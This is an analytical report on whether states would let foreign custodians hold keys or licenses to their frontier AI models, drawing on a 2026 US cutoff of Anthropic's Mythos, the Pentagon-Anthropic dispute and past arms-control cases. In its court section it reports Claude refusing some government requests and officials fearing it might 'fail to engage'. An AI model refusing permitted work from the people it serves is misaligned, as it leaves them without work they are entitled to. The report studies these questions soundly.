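Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. One policy researcher told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the difference in treatment. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the reaction "strictly nationalist". According to Newsday (2026), he said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American firms could lose value if they abruptly cut off access. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis to warn about depending on a single provider.

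Diplomats at the summit talked mainly with Lutnick about a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners", which might have been countries or companies. They did not get an immediate exemption. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the leaders did not discuss the order when they met the heads of the AI companies.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

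European access remained uncertain after the formal order ended. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first, although similar American organizations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a reported White House request that American agencies test new models before the British institute does. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Still, an ally could lose early access without any published order to protest against.

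### From an export order to a withheld key

The June order is good evidence that a government will cut off access to a frontier model within hours on security grounds, even for allies and even when the developer disputes the danger. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, divide the world into producer states and dependent states, and conclude that access to such models is a privilege the producer can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances. Outside key custody would make a producer state dependent too, at least for permission to run its own model, and American officials know from their own conduct how quickly that permission could be withdrawn.

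However, the evidence for what a foreign key-holder would do is indirect. No treaty or foreign key-holder was involved in June. The United States, the leading state, denied its customers access by giving an order to a company under US law, and the weights never left American control. The episode doesn't show that a smaller country holding a key would treat the United States the same way.

Even the American motive is uncertain. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* suggests that the Commerce Department may mainly have wanted Anthropic to take the models offline, and that banning foreigners was a way to do this. Sacks's account fits that reading. If the reading is right, the order is weaker evidence of how Washington views its allies than of how a government acts when it wants a quick result and has only a crude tool.

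A custodian who objected to one military use could withhold a key or a license, but this would also stop the model for hospitals and tax offices that run it on the same machines. Anthropic had a similar problem when it could not separate foreign users from Americans in time, and everyone lost access to the models. Separate keys for separate uses might help, if the custodian could trust the home state to keep those uses apart.

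A legal order also leaves more room for argument than a cryptographic lock. Export lawyers told Reuters that the June order had a weak legal basis, because customers use an AI model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. Anthropic could negotiate in Washington and, in principle, could have challenged the order in an American court. If a custodian stopped responding, the home state could complain to an international tribunal, but the chips would still need a valid signature to run, whatever the tribunal decided.

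### Why Europe built Galileo

Chavez sees GPS as a limited precedent for a government giving up the power to degrade a service that other countries use. The US military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own, a practice known as Selective Availability. In 2007, Chavez notes, the United States committed to building future satellites without this capability.

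The EU built its own system, Galileo, anyway. European governments wanted work for their space industries and a more accurate signal, and they also feared that the United States might degrade or deny GPS in a crisis where Europe took a different side. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and its first services began in December 2016, after Europe had spent billions of euros. Most of the governments that paid for it were American allies, and the United States had never cut them off from GPS.

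Britain's experience with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, also shows the risk of depending on allies. Britain had helped pay for Galileo as an EU member, but after it voted to leave, the EU would not let it keep its full role in the encrypted signal reserved for governments. In 2018 Britain gave up its plans to use that signal for its armed forces.

The comparison only partly supports the fear of a kill switch. Europeans accepted an American switch for many years while they built an alternative, and they never stopped using GPS. An ordinary phone now combines signals from both systems. The case shows that governments will spend a great deal to escape dependence, but not that they will refuse a useful service to avoid it.

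Europe had no satellite navigation system of its own in 1999, so GPS gave it a capability it lacked. The United States and China already have working frontier models, and letting outsiders hold the keys would make them newly dependent on others to use those models. In return, they might gain some control over a rival's model or a lower risk of catastrophe. Refusing this dependence at the start would be easier than ending it later, as Europe did by spending 17 years building its own system.

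### What a shutdown would cost the custodian

The arithmetic above assumes that every custodian is equally likely to refuse, and it leaves out the consequences of refusing. In practice, a custodian that cut off a major power would face retaliation. Shortly before the Evian summit, Trump threatened France with a 100 percent tariff on wine because of a 3 percent tax on digital services. A French official who held part of the key to an American model would expect a far harsher response to a refusal. For a small country that relied on the United States for its defense, the probability of a deliberate refusal in an ordinary dispute might be much lower than 0.2.

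The June order had drawbacks for the United States too, even though its allies had little power to retaliate. Macron promised new funding for French AI, and RUSI mentions a group of British companies that announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Some of this was already under way, since the European Commission had presented a plan for technological independence before the order. Chavez argues that each visible cutoff gives partners another reason to replace American technology, and that some may turn to China. If this is right, a custodian that wanted to keep its role would use its power sparingly, because a home state that had lost its model once would probably never renew the arrangement.

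Fear of retaliation makes a small custodian less threatening to the home state, but also less useful to everybody else. A rival would see little value in a key-holder that was too afraid of American tariffs ever to refuse. A custodian strong enough to stand up to the United States would have to be another great power or a large bloc, and American officials would be much less willing to trust either.

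China and the United States could each hold a share of the key to the other's model, so that either could answer a shutdown with one of its own. That threat would discourage both from acting over a minor quarrel. It would work less well if one model was much more valuable than the other, because the country with the less valuable model would lose less in an exchange. It might fail altogether in a war, when each government would give up some of its own capability to deprive the enemy of more. The threat of retaliation also can't prevent a shutdown that happens because a custodian has lost its key or gone offline, since the custodian didn't intend it.

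A treaty could limit the reasons for which custodians may refuse to sign. Chavez proposes that the United States cut off allies only for a short list of permitted reasons, with advance notice, a chance to correct the problem and continued service for essential public needs. Custodians could accept similar rules, or even guarantee the home state a minimum level of use. But a written rule would not stop a custodian from withholding its signature. Unless the hardware enforced the guarantee, the home state would be relying on the custodian's good faith when it had most reason to doubt it.

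### Could the home state break the lock?

The home state would have the chips, the buildings, the encrypted file and some of the world's best engineers. It could open chips in a laboratory to extract their secrets, or look for a flaw that let them run without a license. If each chip sat in a tamper-proof enclosure that erased its keys when opened, a failed attempt would ruin the chip. But a state with tens of thousands of chips could lose hundreds while it learned, and it could copy the encrypted file as often as it liked. It is unclear whether the lock would survive, since Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government.

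Replacing the model might be easier than breaking the lock. The people who trained it would still work in the country and know how they did it. With enough chips outside the custody system, they could train a similar model without giving foreigners a share of the key. In the meantime, the government could use an older model or one with published weights, and its systems would still work, though less well. A shutdown would therefore probably be more of a temporary disruption than a permanent loss.

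Even a temporary shutdown can decide a war or a commercial race. Suppose the home state needed 180 days to break the lock or train a replacement. It would be without its best model for up to about three months if its license had at least 89 days left, or for almost the whole 180 days if it had a 24-hour license. Either gap is a serious loss if a president believes that a year's lead in AI is decisive. If the home state could defeat the lock before its license ran out, it would have little to fear from a shutdown, but the other parties to the treaty would gain very little control over its model.

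## What could a foreign key-holder learn by handling the keys?

A custodian that approved every request would still learn something from the requests, so a home state could fear custody even if it never expected a shutdown. It might worry that the custodian would see the model's weights or work out from the requests how the government uses the model. It might also worry that the custody equipment would give foreign intelligence services a hidden way into its data centers. A defense against one of these dangers often does little to prevent the other two.

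### Could the custodian see the weights?

To read a model, a custodian needs both the complete decryption key and the encrypted file. A license or a single share of the key is not enough, so the weights are in danger mainly if several custodians combine their shares and one of their intelligence services steals the file.

The custodian might also learn about a model by testing it. A treaty might require the custodian to check that the model is the one the home state declared, or to test what it can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing such tests in a trusted execution environment, where the chip runs only code that both sides have approved and neither side sees the other's secrets. Their doubt about whether today's chips could resist a government applies here too.

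A leak of the weights would be permanent, but a home state can reduce this danger more than any other through its choice of design. For example, it could accept licenses but refuse to hand over any part of a decryption key.

### What a request gives away

A custodian that only releases keys sees much less than a foreign company that runs the model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic alleged that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude, including more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July. According to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, the material included police data and footage from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them near military facilities. China's internet regulator reportedly began investigating whether police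 and military data had reached American models. Anthropic could see this material because its own machines were answering the requests, whereas a custodian in another country that only released a key at start-up would have seen none of it.

The custodian would still see the requests for keys or licenses. The table below is inferred from what these requests would probably have to contain.

| Visible in the request | Why a custodian might want it | What it could reveal |
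|---|---|---|
| Time | To know when a permission starts and ends | Working hours, night shifts and sudden bursts of activity |
| Number of chips | To enforce an agreed limit | How heavily the home state relies on the model, and how much it holds in reserve |
| Site | To check that the model runs only where declared | Which agency is using the model, and where an enemy could attack it |
| Software version | To confirm that the machine runs approved code | When a new model enters service, and which sites have not installed a security fix |

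Some of these details can be made less precise. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. This method might reveal only the chips' general area, which would be enough to enforce a rule that they must stay in the country. But a custodian who had to confirm that a model was running in a particular building would need to know where that building is.

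A single request reveals little, but after a year of requests the custodian would know what an ordinary day looks like at each site and could notice unusual ones.

### A hypothetical ministry

Suppose a defense ministry uses a frontier model for planning, and each license from a foreign key-holder lets one server run for one day. The ministry normally draws 40 licenses a day. One Monday it draws 90, and the key-holder infers that the ministry is preparing an operation.

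The jump is too large to be random variation. If each server were needed independently of the others, the daily total would usually vary by about six (the square root of 40), and this total is 50 above normal. But the ministry might be holding an exercise, rushing to finish a budget or dealing with a software fault.

How much the custodian learns depends on how common those other explanations are. Suppose the ministry is preparing an operation on 1% of days, and that a jump of this size occurs on 60% of those days and on 2% of all others. Over 10,000 days, a jump would occur on 60 of the 100 days of preparation and on 198 of the 9,900 other days. So 60 of the 258 jumps, or 23%, would come from a real operation. In this invented example, a jump in the log of license requests could raise the custodian's estimate of the chance of an operation from 1% to 23%.

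That would be a good reason to look more closely, but not enough to justify an accusation. If a satellite then photographed something ten times as likely to be seen during preparations as at other times, the probability that preparations were under way would rise to about 75%. The requests are therefore most useful to a government that already has satellites and spies. They are much less useful to a small neutral country, although another government could exploit them by intercepting that country's communications.

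The home state also has to fear that a rival will draw the wrong inference. In this example, more than three-quarters of the jumps have an innocent cause. A rival could mistake a ministry's exercise for the start of a crisis, put its forces on alert, and so cause a real one.

### Hiding the jump, and what that costs

The ministry could request 100 licenses every day and use only the ones it needed, so that Monday looked like any other day. But on a normal day it would have 60 spare licenses, so it could more than double its use of the model without anyone's approval. If each license had to answer a random number from a particular chip, as in Petrie's design, the ministry would also have to keep 100 servers switched on. If a crisis called for 130 servers, the ministry would have to request extra licenses on the day it most wanted its requests to look normal.

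The ministry could instead collect licenses in advance. A batch of 1,200 would last 30 days at the normal rate of 40 a day, but only 13 days at 90 a day. The custodian would learn of the increase only when the ministry came back early for more. It also could not stop an operation it objected to until the batch ran out, a drawback that long licenses share.

The whole government could instead make a single request. If all its departments together used 2,000 licenses a day, and the total commonly rose or fell by 100, nobody would notice the ministry's extra 50. But the custodian could no longer hold the ministry to a limit of its own, or refuse it without also refusing the hospitals. An office in the home state would have to divide up the licenses, and other countries would have to trust its account of where they went.

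How much these losses matter depends on what the treaty forbids. If it only limits the total number of chips running a model, a fixed daily request does little harm, because the limit still holds. If it forbids particular military uses, the custodian needs to know who is using the model and when. A spy would want the same information, so the home state can't hide the pattern of use without making the rule harder to enforce.

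### How the United States used inspectors in Iraq

The fear that a government would exploit an international body in this way has a precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that two separate eavesdropping operations had used it as cover.

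UNSCOM's leaders knew about one eavesdropping operation. In 1996 the chairman, Rolf Ekeus, allowed inspectors to carry radio scanners because the Iraqi security forces that protected Saddam Hussein were also using coded radio traffic to coordinate the hiding of weapons. In March 1998 the United States took over the work and installed automatic equipment that sent the recordings to its National Security Agency (NSA). *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that officials confirmed Washington shared what was relevant to the inspections and kept other material, including some that might help it destabilize the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything it should. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

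American officials called the extra intelligence a by-product of the inspections, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). That may well be true, but it would do little to reassure a home state, because a custodian's log of license requests would also be a by-product of legitimate work, and a member government could use it for other purposes.

UNSCOM's chairmen, Ekeus and his successor Richard Butler, apparently did not know about the other operation. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors collected the tapes by hand until March 1996, when a chain of radio relays began sending the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave messages. Most of these messages had nothing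 to do with banned weapons. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. Gellman also reported that the CIA had told the chairmen's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to help keep headquarters staff from interfering.

The evidence for this operation is weaker. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny his account. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Ekeus found the story hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas. If Gellman's account is right, a host government with physical access to the equipment still failed to find what was in it.

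The officials told Gellman that they had knowingly risked discrediting international arms control because so much was at stake in Iraq and they thought discovery was unlikely. A government could reason the same way about a frontier model. According to Gellman, the United States kept the secret from UNSCOM's chairmen but shared it with their deputy. A home state would therefore need to trust a custodian's head, its senior staff, and the people who supply and repair its equipment.

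The revelations made it harder to restart the inspections, which had already ended when Iraq shut the inspectors out after American and British air strikes in December 1998. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended on 27 March 1999 that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. A custodian could adopt the same rule to make its staff more independent, but the rule would not reveal an antenna in a device that a government had supplied.

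A custodian could not simply avoid intelligence agencies either, because it would need their tips to find unregistered chips or a hidden readable copy of a model. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that agencies and inspectors need each other, because agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity and inspectors have the legitimacy to go and check. He concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both but critical to verification. Acton is defending tips from agencies to inspectors, whereas the trouble in Iraq came from information passing from inspectors to agencies. A treaty could allow the first and forbid the second, although an agency that supplied many tips might expect something in return.

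### The Swiss cipher machines

After the Second World War, the Swiss company Crypto AG became a leading supplier of machines for encrypting government messages. It had customers in some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan (Daily Sabah, 2020). In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) reported that the CIA read the messages of allies as well as adversaries for decades. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) notes that specialists had long known about the rigging, and that the new evidence was a classified CIA history of the operation.

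Buying from neutral Switzerland did not protect Crypto AG's customers, and states would have the same reason to ask who had built a key server in Geneva. But those customers also accepted finished machines from a company whose owners they did not know. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, and today's leading AI states would probably be just as careful. They have the engineers to examine custody equipment or build their own, so the case supports refusing sealed foreign hardware more than it supports refusing every kind of custody.

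### Chinese suspicion of American technology

China has already objected to American chips on these grounds. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator was worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and a claim by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technology was mature, according to the announcement quoted by TRT World (2025). Neither the calls nor the claim shows that the H20 had such features, but the regulator expected NVIDIA to prove that it did not.

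NVIDIA denied it immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published a longer denial in English and Chinese the next week. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that nobody should build such controls, because they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA had a commercial motive, since it wanted to sell chips in China and discourage new rules in Washington. Still, its argument applies to custody, because even if a treaty removed the objection that a control is secret, any control that can stop a chip would remain a target for people outside the treaty.

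Custody would require features much like those the regulator suspected. A license that lapses is a form of remote shutdown, and attestation can show where a chip is and what it runs. China might tolerate these features in a device its own engineers had helped design, but it would be much harder to persuade to accept them in a chip from an American company.

A 2026 software dispute had a firmer factual basis. On 8 July the Chinese government warned, through a vulnerability database it runs, that several recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. An Anthropic employee had already explained that the code was part of an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorized resellers and stop other developers from training models on Claude's answers (Huang, *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities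 in Anthropic's Claude Code*). Anthropic later replied that it had never authorized anyone in China to use the tool (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*).

The Chinese warning concerned one Anthropic coding tool and told users to "promptly uninstall or upgrade" to a version without the code, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). MacCarthy describes the warning more broadly, as an instruction to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models because they allowed American surveillance. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, went further than the notice and banned its employees from using Claude Code at work.

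If the employee's explanation is right, Anthropic used the code to enforce its own rules about who could have access. That required collecting information, which the Chinese authorities regarded as surveillance. A custodian would be in the same position, because it could not check where a model was running without collecting the model's location.

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, linked China's concern about Anthropic to a wider fear that American companies share customers' data with the US government or military, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The suspicion is mutual. MacCarthy notes that the US Defense Department already bans Chinese models from its systems. Each country would therefore very likely reject custody equipment that the other had built alone. It is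 less clear whether they would reject equipment from a third country or a joint project.

### What nuclear inspectors were kept from seeing

Nuclear states had similar fears and accepted inspections anyway. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments have already managed. He calls a problem manageable if governments adopted a nuclear inspection system that faced a problem at least as hard, and the system worked.

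Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Host countries examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival and escorted them throughout their visits. Baker also quotes a statement by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nobody had substantiated a leak of its confidential safeguards information since 1970. That is the agency's own account, and it would not include leaks that went undetected.

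UNSCOM is not among the three kinds of treaty Baker reviews, but one precaution he lists, barring some monitoring cameras from transmitting live pictures to distant inspectors, might have helped there. The Americans could hide antennas in the relays in Iraq only because UNSCOM had stopped collecting tapes by hand and begun transmitting. A custodian that wants continuous contact with every chip would be making a similar choice.

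Baker's optimism depends on engineers finding ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are doing. He was also considering rules on the training of large models, not foreign control of keys. The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest for the fear that a custodian will learn how a model is used, because inspectors visit occasionally, while a custodian issuing daily licenses would receive a report every day.

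START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, addressed a problem similar to the ministry's. In a crisis, either country could disperse its nuclear forces to protect them and suspend almost all verification while it did so, without showing the other where its missiles were going. A custody treaty could contain a similar clause, but licensed chips, unlike missiles under inspection, would stop working if the arrangement were suspended, so the home state would need a reserve of licenses. The custodian would probably still know that a crisis had begun, because the home state would stop making its usual requests.

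Researchers on warhead verification have developed another method, the information barrier, which lets an inspector confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. The barrier is a device that sits between the radiation detector and the inspector and reduces the measurement to a yes or a no, such as a green or red light. The host worries that the device will store the secret measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light, so both need to be able to examine it.

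A custody system could use the same idea. A processor in the data center could check the software version and site against the rules and send the custodian only confirmation that the request complied. This would protect the weights and hide two of the four details in the table. The custodian could still count the requests and see when each one arrived, which was enough to reveal the ministry's busy Monday. Somebody would also have to build the processor, which would itself be custody equipment.

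### Hardware that rivals build together

Aarne and Petrie consider how countries that distrust each other could build such equipment. The countries could design it together and make each side justify every choice, so that a deliberate weakness would be harder to slip in. This concern applies even to published designs, and Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards.

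Rival blocs that cannot work together could each make their own processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest the extra cost might be bearable, with the security measures perhaps rising from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

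Duplicate processors would make spying harder, but they would also make the device less reliable. If a mismatch between their outputs locks the device, a bloc that wanted to stop its rival's model might only have to make its own processor give the wrong output. To prevent this, the designers would need a way to tell sabotage from an accidental fault.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make them hard for the other to open. They reject this approach for the processor inside, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

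A sound design is no help if someone alters the device in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample, such as one device in a thousand. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance would be only about 1%, and they warn that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a model. Sampling would therefore defend much better against large-scale cheating than against the theft of one model. To make theft harder, they would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not predict where an altered one would end up.

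Joint or duplicate hardware is the best available answer to the fear of a backdoor, and it also protects the weights from anyone who would have used one. But it is only a proposal, and it does not limit what the custodian can learn from legitimate requests. If the ministry needs 90 servers, it must request 90 licenses even if its processors are flawless, unless the treaty lets it hide the number and the other parties accept weaker oversight.

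## What military options would a state lose?

A state that let outsiders hold the keys to its best model could lose military options in four ways. Permission to use the model in a crisis might come late or not at all, and asking for it could reveal what the state was planning. The outsiders might object to a use that the state's own law allows. If the treaty collapsed, the state might be unable to expand its use of the model quickly. These losses would matter to the American military, which already uses frontier models in wartime.

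### What the American military does with frontier models

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the department to use its models for foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company had a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам* reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI also received awards.

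A defense official said that parts of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude and other AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Defense One's *Pentagon's war on Anthropic based on 'dubious' legal thinking and ideology*). The military confirmed using AI tools in the campaign and said that people made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

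These accounts don't explain what Claude did in either operation, so it is hard to judge how much Claude mattered. The official told Defense One that Central Command had many AI tools and that losing Claude would not affect operations. But the same official said that the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model, and that a command's usual model would outperform a replacement. On this account, Claude was useful and slow to replace, but the military could fight without it. None of this shows how much China's armed forces depend on Chinese models.

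### Four losses and the powers that cause them

In a crisis, the home state might urgently need to use the model more, and the custodian could prevent this by refusing or simply not replying. Armed forces change their software slowly. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its systems, it allowed 180 days, but a military with a 24-hour license might have to manage without its model within a day. A military exemption would remove this danger for the machines it covered, because they would need no foreign approval. The danger would remain for any extra computers the armed forces borrowed from companies once fighting started.

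A state would lose secrecy and surprise because custodians could observe its requests for permission. The loss would be greater if the treaty required the state to explain each request, since a custodian friendly to the target could warn it. Exempting military chips would remove these requests, but other records might still reveal the preparations. Suppose a country runs 20,000 licensed civilian chips and moves 3,000 of them into exempt military service before an attack. The custodian would see renewals fall by 15% and might guess the reason. The military could avoid this by keeping a large reserve of exempt chips idle, but its rivals would then worry about what the reserve was for.

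A custodian that knows the purpose of a request can also refuse because it disapproves. It may refuse even a request that is legal under the home state's law, because countries have accepted different rules of war. More than 100 countries belong to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids them to use these weapons or help anyone else use them. The United States and China never joined. If an American model were helping to plan a strike with cluster munitions, an official in a member country might think it illegal to sign the license, even though American law allowed the strike.

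A state would usually lose this freedom to choose its purposes only if a custodian could both see how it used its models and block those uses. But a custodian that knew nothing about individual uses could still refuse all licenses during a war it opposed. An exemption for military uses would help only with those that every party accepted as military, and the parties could argue for years about whether it covered spy agencies, border police and companies that design weapons.

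Fourth, a state would lose the option of quickly expanding its military's computing power after the treaty failed. Suppose a state has a million AI chips and the treaty exempts 50,000 of them for its armed forces. If the treaty collapses, the military can keep using those 50,000, but the other 950,000 stop working as their licenses expire. The state then has to defeat the locks or build new chips before it can use more than the exempt 50,000. The cause is again the power to deny, but nobody has to exercise it, because the chips stop without new signatures and the arrangement that supplied them no longer exists.

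An exemption would help least with this loss, because it would cover the military at its peacetime size, and the state would want the chips for a much larger effort. The treaty could promise to unlock every chip when it ended, but then any member could free its chips by withdrawing. For the other members, one of the treaty's main benefits would be that it slows a rival's expansion.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

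The best documented case of a leading state rejecting outside control over a model involves one of its own companies. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that fire without human involvement). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

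The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. It objected to a supplier having a say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call is the closest thing in the dispute to a custodian approving each run. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

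A second incident involved an actual operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identified it as the capture of Maduro. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a military software supplier. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but defense officials had begun to wonder whether they could count on Claude.

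On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

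The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government normally uses the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

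### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In its reply that month, the government raised the fear of a kill switch, even though the company is headquartered in San Francisco. It argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behavior "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone was crossing its limits.

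Anthropic answered in April that it had no kill switch and could neither see nor control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them in classified settings, Axios' *Anthropic* reported. No one later disputed the details in the California court. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the department or its contractor runs. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before using it. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

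The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic with the next version. When the D.C. Circuit appeals court heard the case in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas said the military would need a new model within three months anyway, so it hardly mattered whether Anthropic could change the current one (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

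### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth labeled Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged each in a different court (Anthropic, 2026). One law covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the label under the "adversary" law. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. As a result, for several months Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not take new Pentagon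 contracts.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. As evidence, she noted that the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

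On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, however "noble" Anthropic's intentions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin had examined one such episode, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the limits malicious. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

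Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let the Pentagon threaten any contractor whose terms it disliked.

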